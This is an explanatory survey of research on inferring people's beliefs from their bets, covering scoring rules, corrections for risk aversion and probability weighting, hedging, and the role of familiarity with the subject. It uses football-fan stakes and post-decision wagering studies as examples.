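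Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, thinks much of the argument is about words. Kahneman and Tversky never said that weighting was rational or limited to risk. They derived it from general features of perception, so finding it in riskless tasks supports their theory. Wakker sees complexity as one cause of weighting and expects better experiments to confirm the pattern in mirrors.

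Theorists have started to build complexity into models of choice. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) treats a gamble as more complex when its outcomes seem less alike, and adds a dislike of complexity to the risk aversion that comes from utility. Under this model, a researcher who measured a person's caution would get the two combined.

Another idea is to ask people how certain they are that they made the right decision, and treat low certainty as a sign of a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues tested this in 2026. People may easily misread the question and answer how certain they are of getting the money. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, a response to that work, quotes a check question that separates the two meanings. The confusion would be even more likely with football bets. A fan who says they are "70 percent sure" about a $3 stake could easily mean that they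 are 70 percent sure Seattle will win, not that $3 was the right amount to bet.

### When a correction carries over to football

If the way a fan weights chances is a stable preference, a correction measured with red balls should also work for the fan's bets on Seattle, though it would not account for any preference for betting on a subject the fan knows.

If weighting comes from blurred perception, the correction depends on details of the experiment. People adjust toward the chances they expect to see, so a researcher who uses only draws between 0.5 and 0.9 could measure different weights from one who uses the full range. A fan who has only a vague sense of their belief about Seattle may also adjust more than they would for a stated chance, such as a bag with exactly seven red balls in ten. Their stake would then be closer to what they would bet on an average chance, and the researcher's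 correction would be too small for a strong belief.

If complexity is the cause, the format of the task matters most. When Oprea asked people to name a price instead of working down a list, valuations changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk. Weights from a price list could therefore predict a person's stakes poorly, even on the same day. Using bonus wagers for the red balls as well removes this difference in format, but the football bet is still harder because the fan has to estimate Seattle's chances themselves.

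A riskless version of the bonus wager would help show how much of a fan's caution is about risk. Suppose the charity receives the average result of a bet with a 0.7 chance of winning, so that every dollar staked adds 40 cents for certain. The best stake is the full $7, which brings the charity $9.80. Someone who understands the rules, wants to help the charity and still stakes $3 has made a mistake. If many fans did this, the θ that fits their football stakes would partly measure how hard they found the task, and could change if someone explained the bet more clearly.

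## Experiments that correct bets for risk attitudes

Economists already use a version of the bonus wager, which they call the linear scoring rule. With a maximum payment of $100, the rule pays $1 for every percentage point a person gives to the outcome that occurs. Someone who reports a 74 percent chance that a Democrat will win an election receives $74 if a Democrat wins and $26 otherwise. A person who stakes $24 of a $50 bonus on a Democrat at even odds ends up with the same amounts. Reporting q percent for an outcome is the same as staking q − 50 dollars on it, or 50 − q dollars on the other outcome if q is below 50.

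The results for bonus wagers therefore apply to linear reports too. Staking the Kelly share, 2p − 1 of the bonus, is the same as reporting p, so a person with logarithmic utility (an r of 1) who considers only this money reports what they believe. If r is below 1, the report is further from 50 percent than the belief, and if r is above 1, it is closer. A risk-neutral person reports 0 or 100 percent.

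The quadratic scoring rule subtracts an amount proportional to the square of the error from $100. A report of 50 percent pays $75 whatever happens, and a report of 74 percent pays $93.24 if the person is right and $45.24 if they are wrong. Moving from 50 to 74 percent risks $29.76 to gain $18.24, while the linear rule risks $24 to gain $24. The terms also get worse as the report rises. One more percentage point gains or loses about $1 near 50 percent, but near 75 percent it gains 50 cents if the person is right and loses $1.50 if they are wrong. A risk-neutral person with a belief of 0.75 stops at 75 percent, because 0.75 × 50 cents equals 0.25 × $1.50. In a bonus wager the terms never change, so only the person's own caution limits the stake.

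Under the quadratic rule, risk-averse people report probabilities closer to 50 percent than their beliefs. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, calculate that someone who believes 0.7 and values x dollars at x^0.57 (r = 0.43) does best to report 66 percent. Under the linear rule, the same person would report about 88 percent. To recover the belief, a researcher has to adjust the quadratic-rule report up and the linear-rule report down.

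### Students betting on the 2008 election

In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) asked 140 students at the University of Central Florida to report probabilities in the week before the 2008 US presidential election. Half the students used the linear rule and half used the quadratic rule. They made each report by moving a slider between 0 and 100 percent, and the screen showed what every possible report would pay. Three questions were about the election, and another asked whether a randomly chosen man in the room would do better than a randomly chosen woman on a test of reading people's thoughts from their eyes. The students also made three reports about balls in a bingo cage. One of each student's seven reports counted for money.

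They then made 45 choices between pairs of lotteries with known chances and prizes of up to $100, and one of these choices also counted toward their earnings. Students earned about $90 on average, but one left with $3 and another with $205.

Andersen and colleagues used the lottery choices and the reports together to estimate what the students believed. This is called joint estimation, and it works as follows:

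1. The researchers choose trial values for how curved the students' utility function is and how often they make mistakes.
2. They calculate the expected utility of each lottery. From the difference within a pair, they work out how likely a student is to choose each one. If the two lotteries are nearly equal in value, the model makes mistakes more likely.
3. They add a trial value for the belief, such as 0.8 for a Democratic win, and calculate the expected utility of all 101 possible reports. This gives the probability of each report.
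4. A computer changes all the trial values until the choices and reports that the students actually made are as probable as possible.

The students' beliefs about the election don't affect their lottery choices, so a researcher can use those choices to measure the students' risk aversion and then infer their beliefs from their reports. The researcher could instead measure risk aversion in another group from the same population.

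The estimated relative risk aversion rose from 0.49 at $25 to 0.81 at $100. Given a $50 bonus, a student with this utility function would do best to stake about $8 at a belief of 0.55, $24 at 0.65, $38 at 0.75 and $47 at 0.85. The stake rises more slowly as belief increases, whereas Gabbay and colleagues assume that it rises faster when they explain why groups bet more after a discussion. The students were betting larger sums than the football fans, and for themselves, so the fans' stakes may have followed a different curve.

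The table shows the average reports and the inferred beliefs.

| Event | Average report | Belief under expected utility | Belief with probability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man does better than woman on the eyes test | 43% | 42% | 42% |
| Democrat wins the presidency | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| Winner leads by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Winner leads by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

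The corrections are small near 50 percent and larger further away. Under expected utility, the 95 percent confidence interval for a Democratic win runs from 74 to 87 percent, so it excludes the average report. These figures come from the 2010 working paper. A journal version, *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, appeared in 2014.

For the last column, Andersen and colleagues used the weighting function ω(p) = p^0.72. It gives a probability of 0.5 a weight of 0.61 and a probability of 0.9 a weight of 0.93, well above the weights of 0.41 and 0.72 that come from b = 0.7 and γ = 0.6. The function describes an optimist who overweights every chance of winning, would never turn down an even-odds bet, and would happily back either side at a belief of 0.5. That fits badly with football fans who stake nothing. A power of p also can't overweight small chances while underweighting large ones, so it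 can't produce the fourfold pattern.

### How reliable are the corrected beliefs?

Andersen and colleagues expected both rules to pull risk-averse students' reports toward 50 percent, so that every correction would move the reports away from 50 percent. This is right for the quadratic rule, but it holds for the linear rule only if r is above 1, and their estimates of r are below 1 at every amount they list.

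Under the estimated utility function, a student who believed an event had a probability of 0.75 would do best to report about 68 percent under the quadratic rule and 88 percent under the linear rule. The actual average reports for a Democratic win were 69 percent in the quadratic group and 74 percent in the linear group. For the other three events, the two groups' averages differed by at most one percentage point. If each average for a Democratic win were one student's best report, it would imply a belief of about 0.77 under the quadratic rule and about 0.65 under the linear rule. Yet the belief estimated from all the data is 0.80, higher than both.

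The likely reason is that the model allows for mistakes. A person whose best report is 88 percent can err much further down than up, so random errors pull the average report toward the middle. The underlying belief must then be stronger to produce the same average. The model also assigns the whole group one belief per event, adjusted only for the scoring rule, so it counts real differences of opinion between students as errors.

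Under either rule, a more cautious person must have a stronger belief to make the same report. But in another calculation for the five-point margin, when Andersen and colleagues assumed that the students were slightly more risk-averse, the inferred belief fell from 0.730 to 0.728. So the correction from 71 to 80 percent probably depends on how the model handles errors as well as on risk aversion.

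The estimates that include weighting are even less reliable. Optimism makes people bolder, so on its own it implies a weaker belief behind any given report. Including weighting also made the estimated utility function more curved, which implies a stronger belief. But someone with this weighting function and a belief of 93 percent would need an r of almost 4 to report only 69 percent under the quadratic rule. Andersen and colleagues warn that they couldn't calculate reliable standard errors for the 93 and 5 percent estimates.

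They find support for an outward correction in the Iowa Presidential Market, where prices that week implied that Barack Obama had around an 85 percent chance. This support is weak because students in Florida may not have agreed with the market.

Joint estimation is more convincing as a way to show how uncertain an inferred belief is. In the same estimates for the five-point margin, the standard error was 5.4 percentage points when the researchers treated the students' risk attitudes as known exactly, and 7.9 points when they allowed for uncertainty about those attitudes. A researcher who borrows a value of r from another study and treats it as exact will make the inferred belief look more precise than it is.

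### A test with a correct answer

Nobody knows what the Florida students really believed, so their reports can't show whether the correction worked. *Subjective Bayesian Beliefs* (Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) used events with a correct probability. The researchers filled a white box and a blue box with equal numbers of ten-sided dice. Each die in the white box had six white sides and four blue ones, and each die in the blue box had the reverse. The researchers picked a box at random, out of sight, rolled all its dice and announced the colors. If four of five dice came up white, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a 0.77 chance that they came from the white box.

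The 111 participants, recruited at the University of Durham, then bet £3 with each of 19 bookies, whose odds implied probabilities for the white box from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They had to bet on one box or the other every time, so they had no safe option like a 50 percent report or a zero stake. A cautious person then prefers the bet that is more likely to win, even when it pays badly. For example, someone with an r of 0.5 who correctly believes that the white box has a probability of 0.77 keeps betting on white up to the bookie at 0.90 and switches to blue only at 0.95. A researcher who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that the belief was above 0.90.

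Correcting for risk aversion therefore moves these beliefs toward one half, the opposite of what happens with quadratic reports. Antoniou and colleagues found that the correction moved the inferred beliefs further from the correct probabilities, even though the participants' lottery choices showed that they weren't risk neutral. Allowing for probability weighting didn't explain the errors either. The participants may have drawn poor conclusions from the dice, as people in many earlier experiments seem to have done, or the model may have overcorrected. The bets alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants didn't necessarily believe the correct probabilities.

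### Correction curves

A researcher can compare a person's reports on uncertain events with their reports on known chances, as in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*, without assuming a utility or weighting function. Plotting the person's quadratic-rule reports on known chances against those chances gives a curve for correcting their reports on uncertain events. For example, Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues use the statement that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 as an uncertain event in *Appendix D. Experimental Instructions*.

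For the person with an r of 0.43, the curve would look like this if they made no mistakes:

| Known chance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 50% | 58% | 66% | 74% | 84% |

Suppose this person reports 72 percent for snow in Amsterdam. That is three-quarters of the way from 66 to 74 percent, so the belief is three-quarters of the way from 0.7 to 0.8, or about 0.775. In this part of the curve, reports rise by 8 points for every 10 points of belief, so a careless error of 4 points in the report becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected belief.

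The curve corrects for anything that leads the person to report 66 percent for a known chance of 70 percent, even a habit of giving answers near 50 percent. Joint estimation can correct only for the causes included in its model.

Andersen and colleagues call this approach elegant but note that it requires the same people to do both tasks, with the same kind of bet and the same incentives. A researcher who has only old data on football bets can't have those bettors bet on red balls too. Joint estimation could still use lottery choices from similar people, but it would then recover an average belief, not any one bettor's.

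### Paying in chances of a prize

Researchers can also try to design payments that don't need correcting. One way is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in dollars. Economists have experimented with such payments since the 1960s, and by 1990 they had combined them with the quadratic rule. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui developed a general version in *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013).

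Harrison and colleagues use a $50 prize. A person who reports a 30 percent chance that a ball will be red gets 51 points if it is red and 91 if it is white. Each point is a 1 percent chance of winning the $50. If the person really believes the chance of red is 30 percent, their overall chance of winning is 0.3 × 51 + 0.7 × 91, or 79 percent. Reporting 40 percent would lower it to 78 percent, and reporting 50 percent would lower it to 75 percent.

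Since the person ends with either $50 or nothing, the curvature of their utility function doesn't matter. Anyone who prefers $50 to nothing should report honestly, because that gives the highest chance of getting it. Probability weighting doesn't change this as long as a larger chance always gets a larger weight, and the person combines the uncertainty about the ball with the uncertainty about the prize and weights only the overall chance. Someone who thinks about 51 percent and 91 percent separately may prefer a report that brings them closer together.

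Hossain and Okui tested their rule on events with known chances, and found that people's reports were closer to the true probabilities than under the ordinary quadratic rule. Harrison and colleagues studied beliefs, comparing people paid in chances with others paid in dollars. Average reports differed between the two groups in the direction risk aversion would predict. The average reports of people paid in chances also matched the beliefs that joint estimation inferred from the people paid in dollars, which is some evidence for joint estimation too.

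However, paying in chances of winning a prize would make a bonus wager useless for measuring how confident a fan is. Suppose a fan has a 50 percent chance of a prize and can stake any part of it on Seattle at even odds. Staking 24 percentage points leaves a 74 percent chance of the prize if Seattle covers the spread and a 26 percent chance if it doesn't. A fan who wants the highest overall chance of the prize will stake all 50 points whenever they think Seattle is more than 50 percent likely to cover, just as a risk-neutral fan would with money.

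### Matching an event to a known chance

The economist Edi Karni described another method in 2009. A person reports a probability for an event, and a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than the report, the person wins the prize if the event occurs. If it is higher, the person instead plays a lottery with that probability of winning.

Suppose a fan believes Seattle has a 0.7 chance of covering the spread. If the fan reports 0.9 and the computer draws 0.8, the fan has to rely on Seattle and misses a lottery with a better chance. If the fan reports 0.5 and the computer draws 0.6, the fan gets the lottery when Seattle would have been better. With an honest report, the fan always gets the option with the better chance. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion, because both options offer the same prize.

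The matching method's weakness is that people may care about more than the chance of winning. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* gives the example of someone who thinks they have a 60 percent chance of finishing in the top half on a task, but who may prefer betting on themselves to a lottery with a 70 percent chance of winning because they like being in control. The method would then put their belief above 70 percent. A football fan who enjoys backing Seattle could give a similarly misleading answer, even though they can't control the game.

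Small errors also have little effect on a person's chance of winning. In a chance-based quadratic rule, a report that is 10 percentage points off lowers the overall chance of winning by 1 point. In the matching method, it lowers it by only half a point, which is worth 25 cents with a $50 prize. People who find the rules confusing or want to hedge therefore have little reason to avoid such errors.

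Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, lists three ways to present the matching method to participants: as an auction, a draw of random numbers, or a list of choices. In theory all three reward honesty equally, but participants may not realize that honesty is in their interest.

### Explaining the incentives

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report honestly when they are paid in chances of winning a prize. They told students the chance, such as 20 percent, that a computer would pick a red urn instead of a blue one, then asked them how likely the red urn was while the correct answer was still on the screen. Reports determined the chance of winning $8, as in Hossain and Okui's method, and all the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning.

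One group of students also saw the exact chances of winning for each report, and another group did not. Students who saw these details gave a false answer 41.5 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for those who didn't. The difference was larger when the true chance was not 50 percent, at 52.8 percent compared with 20.3 percent. More than half of these false answers in the group with the details lay between the true chance and 50 percent.

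The second group's results show that most students could do the task. Learning how the payments worked led many students to misreport. One wrote afterward that by staying at 50 percent "you get a 75% chance of getting the $8 anyways." In another group, students learned about the payments only from feedback after each round. Their reports were false 21.7 percent of the time at the start and 34.1 percent of the time in the last two rounds.

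Some of the false reports seem to have come from trouble with arithmetic. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning reduced them from 52.8 to 39.8 percent when the true chance wasn't 50 percent, but that is still almost twice the rate among students who saw no details. Danz and colleagues then removed the belief question and asked 162 people to choose from 11 pairs of chances. When the first chance in a pair had a 20 percent probability of being the one that counted, 50.6 percent of people chose a pair whose chances were more equal than those in the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. They seem to have wanted a reasonable chance of winning whichever one counted.

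This hedging makes it harder to correct bets using measured risk attitudes. In the experiment, students who were more risk-averse in lottery choices were no more likely to shift their reports toward 50 percent. Danz and colleagues also tried the ordinary quadratic rule. For chances other than one half, 39.2 percent of reports were false when people saw the details, compared with 25.6 percent when they did not. False reports again had no clear link to risk aversion. Short lists of lottery choices measure risk attitudes imprecisely, so these tests could have missed a weak link. But if hedging causes much of the pull toward 50 percent, joint estimation will wrongly attribute that part to risk attitudes. A correction curve would still correct for the hedging if people hedge as much on uncertain events as on known chances.

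The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which students in groups of four competed at adding numbers, then reported how likely they were to have come first. Without the payment details, women's reports were about 15 percentage points lower than those of men who had performed equally well. With the details, the gap was about 4 points and could have been due to chance. Men's reports had been more extreme, so the shift toward the middle affected them more.

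A researcher could leave out the details. Only one of the 60 students in the original group without them asked to see them afterward. A short verbal description of the payment rule, with no table of chances, also did little harm, since students who read it gave false answers 24.5 percent of the time. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this solution, because economists want incentives that work even when people understand them. It also can't be used for bonus wagers, because fans who don't know what a $3 stake can win and lose have no reason to choose $3 over $5.

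Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise questions with clearer rewards. A researcher could ask which outcome is more likely and pay only for a correct answer, or ask whether a belief is above 30 percent if that is the level that matters. The football experiment began with a question of this kind, when fans picked a side. The amount they then staked reveals more about their beliefs, but choosing an amount also allowed them to hedge.

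### Do complicated payments help?

Earlier studies that Danz and colleagues cite found that people reported beliefs more accurately when paid for accuracy. Later online comparisons are less favorable to the complicated methods. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* compared a flat fee, which didn't depend on the answer, with payment in chances and a version of the matching method. People reported known chances, their own factual knowledge and their beliefs about what others knew. They took the least time with the flat fee.

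Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon also tested the same two kinds of payment against simply asking people, as described in the research blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* The payments that reward honesty in theory did not always produce better data.

That comparison used beliefs the researchers had induced, which limits what it implies about football. When the experiment supplies the information behind a belief, people have less to work out and little reason to lie. A fan judging whether Seattle will win by 9 has to think about injuries, recent form and the point spread, and may be tempted to show loyalty. Payment could make that fan think harder and answer more honestly, even if it doesn't improve the answer of someone reading a chance off a screen. To test this, researchers would need to compare paid and unpaid answers about real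 games, and check both sets against the results of many games.

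## Comparing what people and language models say with what they bet

If a fan says Seattle has a 90 percent chance of covering the spread but bets only $1 on it, the two answers seem to conflict. The fan may have exaggerated the percentage, or may believe it and still dislike the bet. Comparing one group's paid answers with another group's unpaid ones can't show which explanation is right for a particular person. Psychologists have therefore asked people what they believe and then offered the same people a bet on it.

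### Betting on near certainty

People often say they are almost certain of something and turn out to be wrong. In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked whether such people mean what they say or just use large numbers loosely. Participants answered factual questions and gave the odds that each answer was right. The researchers then proposed a game that used only answers given odds of 50 to 1 or more.

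The player pays $1 for each of these answers that is wrong. For each answer, right or wrong, the researchers also draw a chip from a bag of 100 white poker chips and 2 red ones, and pay the player $1 if it is red. A red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average, and an answer with odds of 50 to 1 should be wrong equally often. A player whose odds are accurate therefore breaks even, on average, on those answers and makes money on any with higher odds.

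In a hypothetical version, 39 of 42 people agreed to play at some price, and 36 would have lost money on average. When the researchers presented the game as real, 13 of 19 people played. They were wrong on 11.9 percent of the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or more, so odds of about 7 to 1 would have been accurate. With $1 at stake on each side, a player with that error rate loses an average of about 12 cents per answer and wins back about 2 cents from the chips.

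Most of the 19 participants risked what they thought was their own money, which people who only wanted to sound confident should have refused to do. This is good evidence that they were sincere, but their beliefs were still inaccurate. A researcher who inferred those beliefs perfectly from the bets would expect at most 2 errors in every hundred answers, but there were about 12.

Accepting the game is weaker evidence that people believed the exact odds they gave. Players have to compare a bet on their own answers with a bet on a random draw, and people treat those two kinds of bet differently.

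### Betting on what one knows

Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, asked 55 students 30 four-choice questions on subjects such as history and sports. Students rated their confidence in each answer from 25 to 100 percent. For half the questions, they then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a lottery whose chance of winning equaled their stated confidence. A student who had said 75 percent could bet on being right or on drawing one of 75 winning chips from a bag of 100.

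Students' choices between betting on their own answer and playing the lottery depended on how confident they were. If only the chance of winning mattered, and the students had stated their beliefs honestly, they should have had no preference. Among students who played for money, 29 percent of choices favored the student's own answer when confidence was 50 percent or less, compared with 55 percent when it was 75 percent or more. Among unpaid students, the figures were 22 and 69 percent. In a repeat of the experiment, Heath and Tversky made the lottery's chance of winning 6 percent higher than the student's confidence. At 75 percent confidence, 70 percent of choices still favored the student's own answer.

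Someone who prefers their own answers this strongly might accept the poker-chip game even if they thought their chance of being wrong was somewhat higher than 1 in 51. So Fischhoff and colleagues' players were probably very confident, but they may have been less confident than their odds implied.

Heath and Tversky's explanation is that people like to bet on subjects they feel they know about. In the first experiment, students who felt confident usually also felt knowledgeable. To separate the two, another experiment had 108 students answer open questions about the future, such as which movie would win the Oscar for best picture. A student could know a lot about movies and still give the most likely winner less than an even chance. When students gave their own prediction less than an even chance, they preferred betting on it to betting on the matching lottery 61 percent of the time if they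 rated their knowledge as high, and 36 percent if they rated it as low.

Another experiment tested 23 students who considered themselves strong in either football or politics and weak in the other. They gave probabilities for 20 football games and 20 state results in the 1988 presidential election. They then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: one on their strong subject, one on their weak subject and one on a lottery. They usually ranked the bet on their strong subject first and the bet on their weak subject last.

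Heath and Tversky calculate that students who bet on their strong subject gave up 15 percent of their expected earnings. The lottery bets would have won 69 percent of the time, bets on the weak subject 64 percent, and bets on the strong subject only 60 percent. Students overestimated their chances in both subjects, but by more in their strong one.

Heath and Tversky suggest that people who bet can get credit or blame as well as win or lose money. Football experts who win can take credit for their judgment, and if they lose they can call the result an upset. Someone who knows little about football gets no credit for a lucky guess but may look foolish after a wrong one. A lottery falls in between, because nobody gets much credit or blame for drawing a chip.

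Another possibility is that students believed more strongly in their football predictions than they admitted, in which case their bets showed their beliefs more accurately than their stated probabilities did. Heath and Tversky reply that students were already more overconfident in their strong subject. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a student can be overconfident and still report less confidence than they have.

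Their last experiment is more convincing because students gave prices instead of probabilities. In it, 68 Stanford students priced tickets that paid $15 if a statement was true. One group priced a ticket on the statement that more than 85 percent of Stanford undergraduates lived in campus housing, and another priced a ticket on the opposite. The median prices were $7.50 and $10, a total of $17.50, even though the two tickets together always paid $15. For a similar statement about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the median prices were $3 and $7, a total of only $10.

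Students offered more for the Stanford tickets than for the Las Vegas ones, whether the tickets paid out if the statement was true or if it was false. Different beliefs can't explain this, because students who thought the Stanford statement was more likely to be true should have thought it was less likely to be false. Over 12 such comparisons, students offered an average of $7.12 for tickets on familiar subjects and $5.96 for tickets on unfamiliar ones. Heath and Tversky conclude that deriving beliefs from bets is "exceedingly difficult—if not impossible" if people care about more than how likely they are to win.

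### Whether a correction measured on lotteries still works

Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty*, proposed a two-stage model that separates belief from choice. A person first judges how likely an event is, then weights that judged probability as they would weight a known chance. In this model, a fan who judges that Seattle has a 0.78 chance of covering the spread would bet the same amount on Seattle as on drawing a red ball from a bag of 100 balls, 78 of them red.

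The judged probability need not obey the rules of probability. Fox and Tversky use support theory, in which people's judgments depend on how the event is described. A fan might give Seattle a 0.35 chance of winning by 9 to 16 points and a 0.30 chance of winning by 17 or more, but only a 0.55 chance of winning by at least 9. The model predicts that the fan's bets will contain the same inconsistency. A stake therefore reflects the fan's judgment of the event as the researcher worded it.

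Fox and Tversky found that people's choices fitted the model in experiments on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and a simulated economy. These choices also violated expected utility theory's implication that risk-averse people should never value the parts of an event at more in total than the whole event.

This supports using bets on red balls to correct stakes on Seattle, because the two bets would differ only in the first stage. But Heath and Tversky's results suggest that the second stage also depends on how much the fan knows about the subject.

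*The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* (Goodie and Young, 2007) reports a large difference of this kind. Students answered questions such as which of two US states had more people, and stated their confidence in each answer. They could then take a bet that would break even on average if their confidence was accurate. In one version, a student who was 75 percent confident could win 100 points or lose 300.

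Some students knew they were betting on their own answers. Others believed they were betting on a random number with a 75 percent chance of winning, although their earlier answer secretly determined the result. The payoffs and real chances of winning were therefore alike in both groups. Across four versions of the experiment with 226 students, those betting on their answers accepted 75.8 percent of bets, and those betting on apparently random events accepted 55.5 percent.

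Goodie and Young suggest that a task that depends on skill may raise the whole weighting function, which means a higher b in the function used earlier. The size of the effect on stakes is uncertain because the students played for points and could only accept or refuse a bet. At fair odds, many people may be nearly indifferent, so a small change in how attractive a bet feels could change many decisions.

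The effect on b can be roughly estimated from Heath and Tversky's ticket prices. Each statement and its opposite went to different students, so the average belief should be about one half. If students valued every dollar equally, the average price divided by $15 is the decision weight for a belief of one half, and b can be calculated from that weight. The table shows what a $3 stake would imply for a fan with each value of b, keeping γ at 0.6 and θ at 0.069.

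| Subject of the bet | Average price | Implied b | Belief behind a $3 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | $7.12 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| A coin toss | $7.00 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Unfamiliar facts | $5.96 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

By this estimate, a correction measured on chance events is about right for people who know the subject. The football fans in Gabbay and colleagues' experiment had passed a test on the NFL, so they should belong in the first row. The same correction would underestimate the beliefs of people who know little about football by about 9 percentage points, because they bet less on football than on an equally likely chance event.

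Goodie and Young's results suggest a larger error for knowledgeable fans, in the opposite direction. If a fan has a b of 0.7 for red balls but 1 for football, a $3 stake comes from a belief of 0.67, while the correction gives 0.78. This fan would also bet on Seattle at any belief above one half, so a zero stake on Seattle would imply a belief of one half or less, while a zero stake on red balls could come from a higher belief.

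The two studies also differ on who should bet more. Heath and Tversky expect higher stakes only from people who feel competent, while Goodie and Young argue that it is enough that the skill can be learned, even if the person hasn't learned it yet. Novices should therefore stake less than on a lottery if Heath and Tversky are right, and more if Goodie and Young are. Goodie and Young compared students on five topics of different difficulty and found that, at the same level of confidence, students didn't consistently accept more bets on the easier topics.

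A researcher can avoid part of the problem by comparing a fan's bets on different games. With exponential utility, changing b raises or lowers every stake between zero and the cap by the same number of dollars. A fan who stakes $3 on one game and $1 on another therefore has beliefs that differ by 0.46 in log odds, whether b is 0.7 or 1. This comparison works only if the fan feels equally knowledgeable about both games. In another of Heath and Tversky's experiments, 20 students predicted football games over five weeks, and their willingness to bet on a prediction depended partly on how much they thought they knew about that game.

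Heath and Tversky are therefore right that a single bet can't separate belief from a liking for the subject. But a researcher who has several bets from the same person on the same subject can still use them to judge which belief is stronger.

### Wagers as a measure of awareness

Psychologists who study perception have also used bets to test whether people are aware of what they know. In 2007, Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed post-decision wagering, in which a person decides something, such as whether a shape appeared on a screen, and then places a small or large bet on being right. If the person often decides correctly but rarely bets high, the researchers conclude that the person wasn't aware of the knowledge behind the decision.

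*Post-decision wagering* (Persaud, 2009) gives two reasons for preferring bets to questions. Money gives people a reason to reveal confidence that they might otherwise keep to themselves. A bet also avoids words such as "aware" and "confident", which people may understand differently. In *Betting on Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch also argues that asking people to examine their own awareness disturbs it, and that a wager is subtler.

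The best-known participant, GY, has blindsight, which means he can respond accurately to things in part of his visual field without being aware of seeing them. He could bet 1 or 2 on each decision, and he bet 2 on only 48 percent of his correct decisions about the blind part. Persaud and colleagues took this as evidence that he was unaware of what he had seen, since he could have done as well by betting at random.

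The argument assumes that GY was risk-neutral, and so would bet high whenever he thought he was more likely to be right than wrong. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher objected that loss aversion could also explain the low bets. In the simplest model, someone who weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains bets high only when they think their chance of being right is above 0.69. GY could therefore have thought he had, say, a 0.6 chance of being right and still have bet low.

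Colin Clifford and colleagues showed that a model could reproduce GY's results by using the same visual information to decide whether a shape was there and how much to bet. Persaud replied that GY made the profitable choice in the first decision but not the second, which is difficult to explain unless he was unaware. But loss aversion could explain the difference, because a belief of 0.6 is strong enough for GY to say that a shape was there but too weak for a loss-averse person to bet high on it.

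In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) tested whether the size of the stakes alone could change how aware people appeared to be. Thirteen people saw brief, partly hidden strings of letters, decided whether each was a word, and then bet on their decision. The low bet was always 50 pence, while the high bet was £1, £2, £5 or £10, depending on the block of trials. One randomly chosen trial from each block counted for money.

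People recognized words equally well at every bet size, but as the high bet grew, they chose it less often after correct decisions. A researcher who used high bets to measure awareness would therefore conclude that people were less aware of the words when £10 was at stake than when £1 was.

A model with loss aversion fitted these choices much better than one without it. On average, people weighted losses 2.74 times as heavily as gains, but the figure ranged from 1.94 to 4.53. In the simplest model of loss aversion, the belief needed for a high bet would therefore range from 0.66 to 0.82.

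Fleming and Dolan's model also lets the value of gains level off faster than the pain of losses, so larger bets require more confidence. The change in the required chance of winning between £1 and £10 bets counts against Tversky and Kahneman's version of prospect theory, in which a person needs the same chance to accept a bet of any size. This change may also help explain why some football fans staked only $3 of their $7.

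Larger sums also made people's bets less informative. For the words that were hardest to see, how well the bets distinguished right decisions from wrong ones fell by almost half when the high bet rose from £1 to £10. Across all the words, people chose the wrong size of bet 34 percent of the time at £1 and 45 percent at £10. A bonus wager has to involve enough money to make people hesitate, but these results suggest that more money can make weak beliefs harder to infer.

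One response is to measure each person's risk aversion and adjust for it. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* did this with a version of the Iowa gambling task, in which people learn from wins and losses which decks of cards are best. It reports that risk aversion explained some of the low bets but not all. People's risk aversion in a separate test also did not correlate with the risk aversion in their bets on the cards. This suggests that lottery choices may be a poor basis for correcting stakes on football.

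### Simple confidence ratings compared with wagers

If loss aversion distorts bets, asking people how sure they are may work just as well. *Gambling on the unconscious* (Dienes and Seth, 2009) compared the two methods with 70 students. The students first memorized strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed those rules. After each judgment, 40 students bet one or two sweets on being right, and the other 30 said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree.

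The two groups judged the strings about equally well, with 65 percent right in the betting group and 67 percent in the other. Bettors chose the low bet 63 percent of the time, while the others said they were guessing 46 percent of the time. High bets were right 10.5 percentage points more often than low bets, and "sure" answers were right 15.2 points more often than guesses. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that betting was much better at revealing what students knew.

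Dienes and Seth also asked some of the students how much they would pay for lottery tickets. Among bettors, those who offered less, and so seemed more risk-averse, showed less awareness of their knowledge, but there was no significant link among students who gave verbal ratings. The samples were small, with 30 bettors and 20 others, but the link differed significantly between the two groups. Caution affected the bets even though the stakes were only one or two sweets and nobody had to pay if they ended up in debt.

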